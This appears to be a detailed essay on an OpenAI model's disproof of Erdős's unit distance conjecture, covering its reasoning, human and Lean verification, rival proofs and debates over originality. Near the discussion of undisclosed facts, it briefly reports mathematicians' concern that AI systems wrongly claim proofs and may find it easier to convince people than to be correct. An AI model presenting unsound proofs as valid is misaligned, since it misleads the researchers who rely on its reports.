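- All powers of (3 + 4i)/5 have absolute value 1, but with a common denominator they only reproduce Erdős's grid with a single prime.
- In a plane whose coordinates come from a finite field with q elements, n = q² points can have on the order of n^(3/2) unit distance pairs. Such configurations do not carry over to the real plane, where they would violate the known upper bound.

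These failures led the model to the more precise question of whether many vectors of length 1 can be written as combinations of a few fixed vectors with small whole-number coefficients. In Erdős's grid, two fixed vectors are enough.

The remark that number fields "deserve a closer look" comes on the sixth page, during an attempt to prove an upper bound. Any finite arrangement of points can be replaced by one with the same unit distances and with coordinates that are algebraic numbers. The model tried to use this to apply number theory to all arrangements, but the fields involved could have enormous degree. It then considered that the high degree might itself produce counterexamples.

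Within three more pages, the model considers several ingredients of the final proof: ratios α/ᾱ in a CM field, a prime that splits completely, and a tower of fields with bounded root discriminant. It does not pursue the combination at this point because it expects the generators of the prime ideals to be very large in some embeddings.

### A long detour through units

Much of the next thirty pages concerns units. Units are integers of the field, so using them as steps would avoid denominators. CM fields seemed useless for this because their only units with absolute value 1 in every embedding are roots of unity, and there are too few of those.

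The model therefore looked at fields with both real and complex embeddings. Such a field can be built from a totally real field F of degree m by adjoining the square root of an element of F that is negative in one embedding and positive in the others. The new field has one pair of complex embeddings, and the rest are real. It has m − 1 independent units whose norm over F is 1, and these all have absolute value 1 in the complex embedding. They can be much larger or smaller in the real embeddings, so the window has to be big enough to contain them.

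The logarithms of these units' sizes form a lattice. If the number of lattice points in a cube is roughly the cube's volume divided by the volume of one cell, and the cells are not too large, there are many short units. The model calculated that a window of large but constant size would then give each point a number of neighbours equal to a fixed power of n. The rewritten text continues: "This seems too easy. Where is the catch?"

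The model found several possible problems with the construction. Fields with just one pair of complex embeddings cannot form a tower, because the number of complex embeddings multiplies at each step. The cells of the lattice might also be too large, and even if they were small, the lattice might be so skewed that a big cube would contain few of its points. The model could not resolve these problems, and returned to the construction several times before finding another approach.

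### "Suppose optimistically"

On page 39 the model returns to ratios in CM fields. For any nonzero α in such a field, α/ᾱ has absolute value 1 in every embedding, however large α is. The size of the generators, which the model had treated as an obstacle thirty pages earlier, therefore does not matter. Only the denominators do, and they stay fixed if the primes are fixed.

In the next step, which begins "Suppose optimistically", the model considers a hypothetical CM field of high degree in which a fixed prime splits completely into prime ideals that are each generated by a single number. It calculates that such fields would give a fixed power of n and calls the construction "frightening".

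In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Arul Shankar called this paragraph the crucial idea. He observed that the model had moved quickly through ideas until then, but now worked methodically towards the proof. He also noted that a significant majority of its thoughts were attempts to construct a counterexample, which he took as evidence of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try approaches that experts considered long shots, and a predisposition towards constructions. The rewriting may have changed the proportions, but the document contains many attempts to prove an upper bound between the constructions.

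The optimistic assumption was too strong, because the prime ideals might not all be principal, meaning generated by a single element. The model then found that it only needed certain products of them to be principal. There are 2^N products and h(K) ideal classes, so it tentatively estimated that about 2^N/h(K) of the products would be principal. But the pigeonhole principle only guarantees that some class contains that many products, and this might not be the principal class.

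Comparing two products in the same class solves this problem, but the model at first rejected the idea because a generator α of their ratio need not have absolute value 1. About eight pages later, it used α/ᾱ instead, and this became the last part of the published construction of unit steps.

The model dealt with several other difficulties in the same part of the document:

- A skewed lattice might have few points in a particular window. Averaging over all positions of the window made the shape of the lattice irrelevant.
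- Towers over an imaginary quadratic field such as Q(√−5) need not consist of CM fields. The model switched to towers of totally real fields and adjoined i afterwards.
- If the split primes come first, the discriminant of the base field may depend on them and the class numbers may become too large. The model therefore chose the base field first. The split primes could then be enormous, since any positive exponent gain was enough.

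The model also used the known upper bound as a check. If a version of the construction implied an exponent gain above 1/3, some assumption had to be wrong. A gain of 0.001 would not contradict any known theorem.

### The class number and the choice of towers

The class number estimate remained a serious worry. In a tower with bounded root discriminant, one standard estimate contains a factor of about n^n, where n is the degree of the field. The number of choices of prime ideals grows only exponentially with n, so this factor would cancel the whole gain.

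In the final response, the model avoids the problem by counting the ideals up to Minkowski's limit X, which bounds the class number by

C^n · X · (1 + log X)^(n−1)/(n − 1)!

for a constant C. In the tower, log X grows in proportion to n. The power in the numerator therefore includes a factor of about n^n, but the factorial in the denominator cancels it up to an exponential factor. What remains is exponential in n, and enough split primes can outweigh it.

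By page 52, the document has nearly all the parts of a proof that uses towers of 2-power degree above a real quadratic field. The text then returns to the basic question of whether the class group might cancel the gain. The final response instead uses towers of 3-power degree above a cubic field, and these towers are automatically totally real.

### Repeated runs and undisclosed facts

After verifying the proof, OpenAI tested how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation they use while answering. The announcement refers to a chart of the results, but its text gives no success rates, compute budgets or number of runs. Repeated successes would show that the original proof was not a single lucky run, but not how often the models succeed on other open problems. OpenAI ran this test only after it knew that its models could solve the problem.

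In the announcement and the paper, OpenAI did not disclose:

- the name of the model or how the company had trained it
- the computing time and cost of the successful run
- the number of Erdős problems in the collection, or how many the model solved
- the number of attempts at the unit distance problem before the successful one
- the number of wrong proofs the model produced, or how often the grading system accepted them

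The last two items affect how much readers can infer from one success. If the grading system often accepts wrong proofs, its high confidence in a proof means little until a person has checked the argument. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the companion paper, observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them. Readers need to know how many problems were on the list to judge such a result, and that number is missing here.

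Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out in the same paper that the published result leaves out all the times an AI wrongly claimed to have a proof. Many mathematicians have seen such failures themselves, but other readers could easily get a misleading impression of what AI can do in research. She also expected that it would often be easier for an AI to convince people it had a proof than to find a correct one.

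### The proof published by Anthropic

Anthropic's website hosts another disproof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, with the weaker bound n^(1+c·log log log n/log log n). The paper lists no author, AI model or date and does not mention OpenAI's result, so it does not establish that a second AI system disproved the conjecture independently. The separate construction that Terence Tao described, which people found with the help of the AI model Mythos, came after OpenAI's.

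The method in Anthropic's paper is close to the one that OpenAI's model gave up on. Both use units of norm 1 in a quadratic extension as steps, but the method in Anthropic's paper does not need fields with only one pair of complex embeddings. It starts from a tower of totally real fields above Q(√D), where D is the product of the primes from 3 to 23, and adjoins the square root of √D to each field. Since √D is positive in half of the embeddings of each totally real field and negative in the other half, the resulting field K, of degree d, has d/2 real embeddings and d/4 pairs of complex embeddings.

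The steps come from solutions of a² + b² = 4 in integers of K. In a real embedding, (a/2, b/2) is a point on the unit circle. Each solution corresponds to the unit (a + bi)/2 of K(i), whose norm over K is 1. These units form a group with d/4 independent generators, so the number of units in the window grows rapidly as the window gets larger.

A theorem that Johannes van der Corput published in 1936 rules out the possibility, raised by OpenAI's model, that a large cube might contain almost no lattice points if the lattice is skewed. If a convex region is symmetric about the origin and its volume is large compared with a cell of the lattice, the number of lattice points in it is at least proportional to its volume, whatever the lattice's shape. The paper also proves that the relevant cells grow at most exponentially with d.

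With a window of radius d², the number of steps is at least exp(¼ d log log d) up to factors exponential in d, while log n is about 4d log d. Comparing the two gives the bound in the theorem. This bound refutes only the strong form of the conjecture, because its exponent still tends to 1. It improves on Erdős's rate only for extraordinarily large n. With the paper's value c = 1/192, it overtakes n^(1+1/log log n) only when log log log n exceeds 192. The bound would still have counted as a complete answer to OpenAI's prompt, which concerned only the strong form.

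The paper's estimates prove more than its theorem states, because the window does not have to grow with d. If the window's radius M is constant and T = log(M/4), the lemmas give an average of at least (T^(1/4)/B)^d neighbours per point, where the constant B depends on neither M nor d. If M is large enough, T^(1/4) is greater than B, and the average grows exponentially with d. The number of points, n, is at most (2M + 1)^(2d), which is also exponential in d, so the average is at least a fixed power of n, which refutes the weak form too.

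The paper instead chooses M = d², which reduces the gain, and its closing remarks leave open whether the bound can be improved. OpenAI's model had considered a constant window and predicted a fixed power of n before looking for a flaw in the idea. A version of that abandoned approach, using van der Corput's theorem and suitable fields, also disproves both forms of the conjecture.

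## How the proof was checked

OpenAI's AI grading system accepted the proof first, then people at the company checked it, and then outside mathematicians did. According to Bill Gasarch's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, Lijie Chen used the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified its output.

Outside mathematicians received a polished version of the model's answer. Alon and colleagues explain that the model generated the mathematics in one go and that people then used Codex, an OpenAI coding assistant, to improve the exposition.

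Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers. Litt wrote that it "did not take long" to convince himself the solution was correct. He spent much of the following weekend thinking about improvements and variants. The companion paper's bibliography lists the Erdős Problems website as accessed on 9 May, which suggests that outside work began at least eleven days before the announcement.

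### What the nine authors did

According to OpenAI's announcement, a group of external mathematicians checked the proof. The companion paper has nine authors, whose individual contributions describe quite different roles, so not all of them necessarily went through the proof line by line.

| Author | Field | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Combinatorics | Explained the problem's standing and history |
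| Thomas Bloom | Number theory, combinatorics | Traced the prize and asked why people had missed the construction |
| Timothy Gowers | Combinatorics | Commented on what the result says about AI |
| Daniel Litt | Arithmetic geometry | Checked the proof at OpenAI's request |
| Will Sawin | Number theory | Reduced the proof to a single split prime and calculated an explicit exponent |
| Arul Shankar | Number theory | Compared the proof with Erdős's and studied the chain of thought |
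| Jacob Tsimerman | Number theory | Described his own earlier search for a counterexample |
| Victor Wang | Number theory | Commented on the checking and on related number theory |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Number theory | Discussed what readers can infer from the result |

Only Litt writes that OpenAI asked him to check correctness. Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment. He asked Sawin what hint would have helped an expert find the argument. The paper does not record who checked which lemma, though all nine put their names to a complete proof that the abstract calls "human-verified".

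Of the nine, Shankar and Wood had never come across the problem, and Litt knew little more than its statement. Their inexperience mattered little, because the statement is short and the geometric half of the proof uses only averaging and packing. An error was more likely to be in the number theory, and at least six of the nine work in or near that area.

### A second, shorter proof

The companion paper's most useful evidence is its own proof, which takes about four pages, compared with about 18 for OpenAI's paper. The shorter proof's lemma for producing steps of absolute value 1 is also more general than OpenAI's, because it allows any powers of the prime ideals and does not require the primes to split completely.

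Alon and colleagues replaced several steps of the proof, which guards against an oversight that someone rereading it could repeat. They used a single split prime, towers of 2-power degree (which Wang had suggested, according to Sawin), a simpler count of unit steps and a different bound on the class number. That bound comes from a 1989 article by Armand Borel and Gopal Prasad, which ChatGPT helped them find. The theorem would therefore still hold if the model's version of any of these steps contained a mistake. Both proofs still sort ideals by class, project to the plane, and use two theorems from the 1960s: the Golod–Shafarevich criterion and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations. Number theorists have used both theorems for decades.

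The second proof starts from the model's idea, so it is not an independent discovery, but readers can check it without opening OpenAI's paper. Wang estimated that they need the algebraic number theory taught in a first or second semester of graduate study.

Wang also thought that the argument's shortness had made checking "relatively smooth". If it had been somewhat longer, he wrote, participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details. Bloom had already complained of long AI-written papers that nobody read, so we cannot assume that AI proofs will generally be read as carefully as this one was.

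### Tracing the Lean proof

Formalizing a proof reduces the need for people willing to check it. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, and authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics.

In the week of the announcement, *OpenAI Model Disproves Erdős's Planar Unit Distance Conjecture*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, described the result as "Formally verified in Lean". Another Particle.news summary, *OpenAI Model Finds Counterexample to Decades‑Old Unit Distance Conjecture*, credited the formalization to OpenAI researchers and outside mathematicians. The primary sources do not support these claims. OpenAI mentioned a check by mathematicians, and Wang wrote in the companion paper that it would be interesting to see how formalization progresses. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 90* states the problem in Lean,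 which is not the same as proving the result.

The earliest traceable Lean proof came from a different company, Logical Intelligence, on 28 May, eight days after the announcement. The company's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes how its AI system wrote 33,087 lines of Lean. At first the proof assumed about 30 results that Mathlib lacked, but the final version assumes only the two theorems from the 1960s.

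Lean does not check whether an assumed theorem is true, so people have to compare its wording with the literature. A small error in the wording can make the whole proof worthless. For example, in the Golod–Shafarevich criterion, the requirement of more than d²/4 relations, where d is the number of generators, applies only to nontrivial groups. Without the word "nontrivial", the criterion would also cover the group with one element, which has no generators and no relations. It would then imply that 0 is greater than 0, and Lean would accept a proof of any statement from that false assumption.

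After the system's first attempt, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found errors in the formal statements of the assumed theorems, and the system corrected them in its second attempt. Several other mathematicians inside and outside the company also reviewed the statements. Logical Intelligence then ran Comparator, a tool that rechecks a proof with two separate kernels and looks for hidden assumptions.

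A second Lean proof followed in June, reported in *Beyond the Library* (2026). At 14,831 lines, it is less than half as long as the first and assumes the same two theorems. Its authors compared both statements with the original sources by hand.

### The benchmark entry and the remaining assumptions

The mathematician Kim Morrison added the disproof to lean-eval, a public collection of difficult formalization problems. The formal statement is that there is a δ > 0 such that, for every N, some set of n ≥ N points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distance pairs. Morrison's notes describe only the strong form of the conjecture, but because δ is fixed, a proof of this statement refutes both forms.

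The notes also specify that the statement uses a version of the plane with ordinary Euclidean distance. This matters because Lean's default distance for pairs of real numbers is the larger of the two coordinate differences, which would make the problem trivial. If half the points lie on a short vertical segment and the other half on a copy of it one unit to the right, every point in one half is at distance 1 from every point in the other, which gives n²/4 pairs.

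lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses Comparator to check every submission automatically. Its statement of the problem assumes no theorems, so a solution has to prove everything it needs that Mathlib lacks. An older copy of the entry listed the problem as unsolved, but lean-eval now lists it as solved by Axiom Prover, an AI system from Axiom Math. It also lists Axiom Prover as having proved Shafarevich's bound on relations, which the two earlier Lean proofs had assumed. plby's *Erdos90* contains another model-written Lean proof and a version for submission to lean-eval.

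The strong form of the conjecture also has a much simpler formal refutation. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a Lean proof of a one-page argument by L. Alpöge. Like the construction Terence Tao described, the argument uses fields made from many square roots, so it needs no class field towers.

Morrison formalized this argument on 11 June, in one working day, by directing AI systems from Anthropic, Harmonic and OpenAI. The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. According to *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a reader auditing the proof needs to read only one file, which defines unit distance pairs and states the theorem. Comparator checks the rest. The formalization settles the strong form without relying on OpenAI's paper, but it does not address the weak form.

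### Who chose the checkers

OpenAI chose which mathematicians to ask about the proof and released their endorsements with it. Scientific American described the companion paper as "solicited by OpenAI", and Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that the company gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. If one of them had remained unconvinced, the public might not have known. On the first day, anyone who could not follow the proof had to rely on the endorsers' reputations. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the blogger Xena (2026) recalled knowing many of the mathematicians who vouched for the result, "a few of whom I trusted".

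There were some reasons to trust them. *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) points out that one of the nine, Bloom, had publicly contradicted OpenAI's claim about Erdős problems in October. The authors acknowledge funding from public bodies, universities and foundations, but none from OpenAI. A stronger reason for confidence is that OpenAI published the entire proof. Anyone with the necessary training could look for a mistake, and finding one would have made news.

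In a separate paper, Sawin worked out every constant that OpenAI had left unspecified, and found that this rarely made the argument much more complicated. Readers of his version would have been more likely to notice any gap that an unspecified constant might have hidden. Sawin was one of the nine, but many of the people who then worked through his paper were outsiders. Emmerich reproduced his arithmetic, and contributors to MathOverflow reworked individual lemmas to get larger exponents. Those contributors had an incentive to understand each step, because tightening it could improve the bound.

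Competitors also had reason to look for errors. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic employees said the company's Mythos model could also disprove the conjecture, often by a different route from OpenAI's. Their statements are weaker evidence than a published proof, and the Mythos construction that Tao described refutes only the strong form of the conjecture.

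Later papers test the result in different ways. The new counterexamples in combinatorics mostly borrow the idea of using fields of growing degree, so they would survive an error elsewhere in OpenAI's proof. *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026), which studies how long a computer needs to find the two points of a set that are farthest apart, relies on the proof more directly. One of its lemmas has a Lean proof, which the AI tool Aristotle wrote on top of Logical Intelligence's code. This Lean proof assumes the same two theorems, plus Chebotarev's theorem on how often primes split.

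Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but outsiders would need OpenAI's own records to check its account of how the model found the proof. Some commenters on Gasarch's post suspected that the company had tried many prompts and adjusted the system after failures. Others replied that the paper includes the prompt and describes the process as completely automated.

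## How difficult and how original the proof is

Mathematicians agree that the proof is correct but disagree about how hard it was to find. Some point to the many people who had failed at the problem, while others note that the finished argument is short and uses mostly known methods. Most of these judgments come from the companion paper by Alon and colleagues.

### A result for the top journals

Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and he had heard Erdős mention it many times in lectures. He wrote that the AI had done what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". He found the answer surprising and the use of number theory elegant.

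Timothy Gowers said that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. He thought no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that. Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted it for any journal. By comparison, The Decoder noted that several of the Erdős problems solved in early 2026 had needed only a few pages or were at the level of challenging homework.

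Arul Shankar made the strongest claim for the proof's originality. He called it very "human" but extremely ingenious, and concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

### Tsimerman's own attempt

Tsimerman's assessment is the most specific, because he had once looked for a counterexample himself using number fields, at the suggestion of Boris Alexeev, a co-author of the 2024 paper on small point sets. He briefly tried a varying family of fields whose degrees stayed below a fixed bound, but made no progress. Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* confirms that the natural construction with bounded degree gives nothing better than Erdős's rate of growth.

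Tsimerman had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he called this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. This approach requires choosing how large the primes and the window should be, whether to take large products, and how much splitting to require. More splitting makes suitable fields harder to find. He found it hard to keep any guiding intuition while so many quantities changed at once.

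One such decision, to let the window grow with the degree, is why the theorem in Anthropic's *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* refutes only the strong form of the conjecture. Tao described another difficulty. Simply trying to force all the primes to split completely in a field of very high degree requires good error terms in Chebotarev's theorem, which leads to the generalized Riemann hypothesis and Siegel zeros. A number theorist might reasonably give up at that point.

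Tsimerman admitted that nothing in the final solution is very surprising, but warned that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Quanta Magazine reported that in July, two months after the companion paper came out, he announced he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. That may be a reason to discount his praise a little, but it is hardly a reason to doubt his account of his own failure.

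### How much was new

OpenAI's own researchers described the proof's novelty differently. Mark Sellke told Scientific American that the model's construction was "totally different" from the square grid. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". *How AI solved an open math problem*, by the journalist Kathryn Hulick, also reports him saying that the proof was not exactly a "spark of genius" and that such models are good at combining existing things. Bubeck's modest assessment carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit from a grander one.

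Thomas Bloom called the construction a "natural, albeit highly non-trivial, generalisation" of Erdős's lattice, and Tao called it a heavily modified version of that lattice. Sellke is right about how the point sets look, but the unit distances arise as they do in the grid, from many choices between conjugate prime factors.

Number fields of growing degree had also been used in combinatorics before. Alon and colleagues mention sphere packings by Akshay Venkatesh and recent work on equiangular lines, which are sets of lines that all meet at the same angle. Victor Wang added that objects of increasing degree had been decisive in many problems over finite fields. According to the companion paper, the main novelty is in its two lemmas, which produce the numbers of absolute value 1 and turn them into points in the plane.

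### Bloom's four conditions

Bloom was very surprised by the result, but less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he learned that it generalized the original lattice. A proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible", he wrote. To explain why people had missed the construction, he listed four things that a good mathematician would have had to do or know, all at the same time:

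1. Spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. Seriously try to disprove it, even though Erdős had often said he believed it.
3. Believe that generalizing the grid to other number fields was promising enough to justify a lot of work.
4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing results answer the right question about infinite towers.

If Alon is right, many people met at least a weak version of the first condition. Fewer met the second, but perhaps not as few as Bloom assumed. József Solymosi, a co-author of two 2025 papers on unit distances, noted that several specialists had tried to construct counterexamples over the years, according to *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*, by theaivaults. This report is second-hand and does not describe what they tried.

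The third condition was hard to meet because the calculations for any fixed field are discouraging. Most geometers did not meet the fourth, while some of the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper knew the theory but had hardly heard of the problem.

Tsimerman came close to meeting all four conditions and mainly lacked time. Someone also had to decide to let the degree grow while keeping the primes fixed. His case suggests that the list omits this step, or only implies it in the words "the right question".

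Bloom thought the AI had met all four conditions. In his experience, AI gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that people may dismiss as not worth their time, and by drawing on a vast range of technical methods.

### Short solutions to famous problems

Daniel Litt compared the disproof with Zeev Dvir's 2008 proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both settled well-known problems with a fairly short, clever argument.

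Dvir's theorem concerns a set of points, in a space over a finite field, that contains a line in every direction. He showed that in any given dimension such a set must fill at least a fixed share of the space. If it were smaller, some nonzero polynomial of low degree would be zero on the whole set. The lines would then force the highest-degree part of that polynomial to be zero in every direction, which is impossible. Huang showed that if you choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. He put plus and minus signs on the cube's edges so that a short matrix calculation would prove this.

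The unit distance proof resembles Dvir's and Huang's more in length than in prerequisites. A student who knows linear algebra can follow Dvir or Huang, whereas even the four-page proof in the companion paper relies on class field theory. Still, Gowers's and Litt's assessments can both be right. The *Annals* published Huang's paper even though it is only a few pages long, and journals also consider how important a question is and how long people have been stuck on it.

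Litt suggested two reasons why problems like these stay open. People may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or the solution may need ideas from a field that most of them don't know. Both seem to apply here. Litt thought this should make mathematicians somewhat uncomfortable, because it implies that the incentives to specialize have led them to miss out on good work. He told Scientific American that he guessed the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something. Even so, the disproof was the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself.

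### Counting hints

Gowers wanted a more precise way to say how difficult a proof is. His research group at Cambridge, which works on automatic theorem proving, has discussed an idea he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Similarly, the difficulty of a proof is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest sequence of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Anything the experts already know adds nothing to this length, however deep it is.

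This definition has a loophole, because experts can try all 2^k possible hints instead of being given a k-bit hint. Gowers therefore adjusts the measure to something like 2^k + t, where t is the time they need to finish the proof with the hint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts need 1,000 hours with no hint, 100 hours with a five-bit hint and 10 hours with a ten-bit hint. If one possible hint counts as one hour, the totals are 1,001, 132 and 1,034. The five-bit hint gives the lowest total, so the difficulty would be 132. Gowers notes that the formula still ignores the time needed to explore the possible hints, but he thinks one could adjust for that too.

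For the unit distance problem, he proposed a sequence that begins with three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but use prime ideals of bounded norm.

Gowers argued that the first hint should count for more than the single bit needed to choose between two options, because he and most others had been fairly sure the conjecture was true. Learning that something is true provides log₂(1/p) bits of information if one had given it a probability of p. Gowers gave no figure, but as examples, the hint would be worth about 4.3 bits if experts had given a counterexample a 5% chance, and about 6.6 bits if they had given it 1%. OpenAI's prompt did not contain this hint, but its neutral wording did not discourage searching for a counterexample.

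The second hint is so generic that it would give little away, but Gowers thought it would take a mathematician a long way. The points of Erdős's grid are Gaussian integers, so it is natural to try other rings of integers. That leads fairly quickly to fields of the form K = L(i).

Will Sawin supplied the third hint when Gowers asked him what would have helped an expert at that stage. Sawin thought the hint would allow substantial progress but would probably not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Gowers suggested shortening part of it to a generic instruction to try a "non-uniform version", in which the field may change as the number of points grows.

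He thought the whole sequence would be fairly short, even allowing for the surprise. Many of the remaining ideas, such as Hajir and Maire's towers, were already in the literature, so experts would either know them or need only a hint to look them up.

A list of the proof's ingredients seems to understate the work of finding it. In the rewritten chain of thought, the model had several of the main ingredients early on but returned to combining them only some thirty pages later. (The original reasoning filled hundreds of pages, according to Scientific American.) This evidence depends on the rewrite preserving the order of events.

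### Would the same experts have found it?

Melanie Matchett Wood doubted that the problem was beyond human mathematicians. She believed that if someone had assembled the nine authors' expertise a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. That time was at most about two weeks, since OpenAI gave the model the problem about two weeks before the announcement, according to Scientific American.

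Her imaginary team already has the first of Gowers's hints, because its task is to find a counterexample. The choice of so many number theorists reveals much of the second, because before May 2026 anyone recruiting a team for this problem would more likely have chosen geometers. Tsimerman had the equivalent of both hints and still made no progress, though he worked alone and only briefly.

Some evidence supports Wood's view. Her team would have included Sawin, who noticed after reading the proof that a single split prime is enough. There was also more than one way to solve the problem. The Decoder reported that Anthropic employees gave it to isolated copies of the company's coding agent running on its Mythos model, which often took a different approach from OpenAI's. One of the employees, Sholto Douglas, called the result a "cute, simple proof". But Anthropic's staff reported this after OpenAI's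 announcement, when they already knew that a counterexample existed.

Tao wrote that OpenAI's result "came as some surprise", but he could easily imagine it having been reached in two steps instead. A person or an AI would first find the weaker construction with many square roots, as a reasonably natural modification of Erdős's. Someone would then realize that class field towers would improve it and arrive at OpenAI's construction. Each step is smaller than going straight from the grid to the towers, which makes it more believable that a group of experts could have found it.

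Wood's claim is plausible, but nobody can test it on people who already know the answer. It also concerns only the difficulty that remains once somebody has chosen the right question and the right people. She acknowledged this, writing that without the AI's solution there was no particular reason for anyone to look for a counterexample or assemble such a group, or for the experts to agree to take part. She suggested to Scientific American that mathematicians should perhaps spend more time playing devil's advocate.

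### Why Gowers was relieved

When Gowers first heard about the result from Bubeck, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the thought that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was very relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof.

He reasoned that proving the conjecture would have required a major new idea, since it had remained open even after Larry Guth and Nets Katz brought new tools into the field. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, though he wasn't saying this had happened.

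After seeing the solution, he compared it with Guth and Katz's proof on distinct distances. He admitted he was "speculating wildly", but guessed that experts would have needed a considerably longer sequence of hints to find theirs. Nothing in Erdős's grid suggests their argument, which starts with points p, q, r and s where the distance from p to q equals the distance from r to s. Some rigid motion of the plane carries p to r and q to s. The rotations of the plane form a three-dimensional space, and in suitable coordinates those that carry p to r lie on a straight line. The question about distances therefore becomes how often some n² lines in space can meet. Guth and Katz answered it partly by using a polynomial to cut the space into cells.

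Guth and Katz also built on earlier work. György Elekes and Micha Sharir had proposed the step from distances to lines, and the use of polynomials grew out of Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture. An expert who knew both in 2010 would have needed fewer hints than one a few years earlier. Gowers's measure always depends on which experts one has in mind. Number fields of increasing degree would have been a very surprising hint to the geometers who had spent decades on the problem, but much less surprising to the team Wood was thinking of, which was made up mostly of number theorists.

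## What the result shows about AI in research

OpenAI claimed that the disproof was the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics, that the model was general-purpose, and that the same abilities would be useful in other sciences, above all in AI research. The proof is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

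### Complaints about publicity

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. Quanta Magazine wrote that Erdős's problems had become "a series of PR coups" for the largest technology companies. On 21 May, the AI critic Gary Marcus published an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Newport guessed that the model was extremely expensive to run, and expected mathematicians to rely in future on smaller, cheaper models tuned for mathematics. If he is right, the experiment might have had more to do with marketing a new model than with advancing computer-aided mathematics.

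Companies can publicize correct proofs for commercial reasons, so these complaints have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Some critics still treat them as grounds for doubting the proof. In November, Garland (2026), in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, advised readers to be sceptical until experts had had enough time to test the proof, citing OpenAI's financial interest and its withdrawn Erdős claim of October 2025. But by then mathematicians had published a second proof, and two Lean proofs had appeared by the end of June. The withdrawn claim justifies checking how OpenAI describes what its models did, but it is a poor reason to doubt a proof that anyone can read.

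Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" and questioned only what it meant. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca accepted the proof but saw it as a product of "truth-blind generation" and not as evidence that a machine understands mathematics.

### The first prominent problem

AI models had already found new proofs for several Erdős problems, including 728 and 1196, so OpenAI's claim to a first depends on calling this problem "prominent". People outside the company agreed. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers wrote that this was the first time AI had solved a famous open problem without human intervention after receiving it, though he added that it was famous "in my mathematical circles at least". Daniel Litt told Scientific American that it was "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far".

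The result also came at a time of rapid change. In January, Litt had said that models were then at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On 8 May, twelve days before the announcement, Gowers described in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) how the model had done doctoral-level research within about an hour, with no significant mathematical contribution from him. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had until then found most of the new AI solutions to Erdős problems, given how much attention the companies were paying to these problems.

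The word "autonomously" is more open to dispute. Newport wrote that professional mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning, then extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a proof. That would have been a large human contribution, but his account does not fit OpenAI's paper, which prints a final answer of less than three pages containing all the main steps. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI that the model wrote this answer unaided, because they have seen only an edited version of its reasoning.

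Bloom called the AI's proof "completely valid" but said that people at OpenAI and the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper had improved it significantly. Their work made the result easier to understand and extend, but the AI had already proved the theorem. OpenAI's claim of autonomy is reasonable if it covers only the work between receiving the question and giving a correct answer, because people chose the collection of problems and decided afterwards that this answer was worth announcing.

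### One success without a failure rate

Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the published result hides the AI's failures, and Marcus complained of having "a numerator but not a denominator". Not knowing how many attempts failed limits what one can infer about the model, but it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

In two published tests, other AI systems solved under 3% of the open Erdős problems they were given. Google DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of 353, and GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 that Bloom selected for their interest and difficulty. At that rate, a model given a hundred problems would solve about three. If it presented all its answers as proofs, someone would have to find the three correct ones among the hundred.

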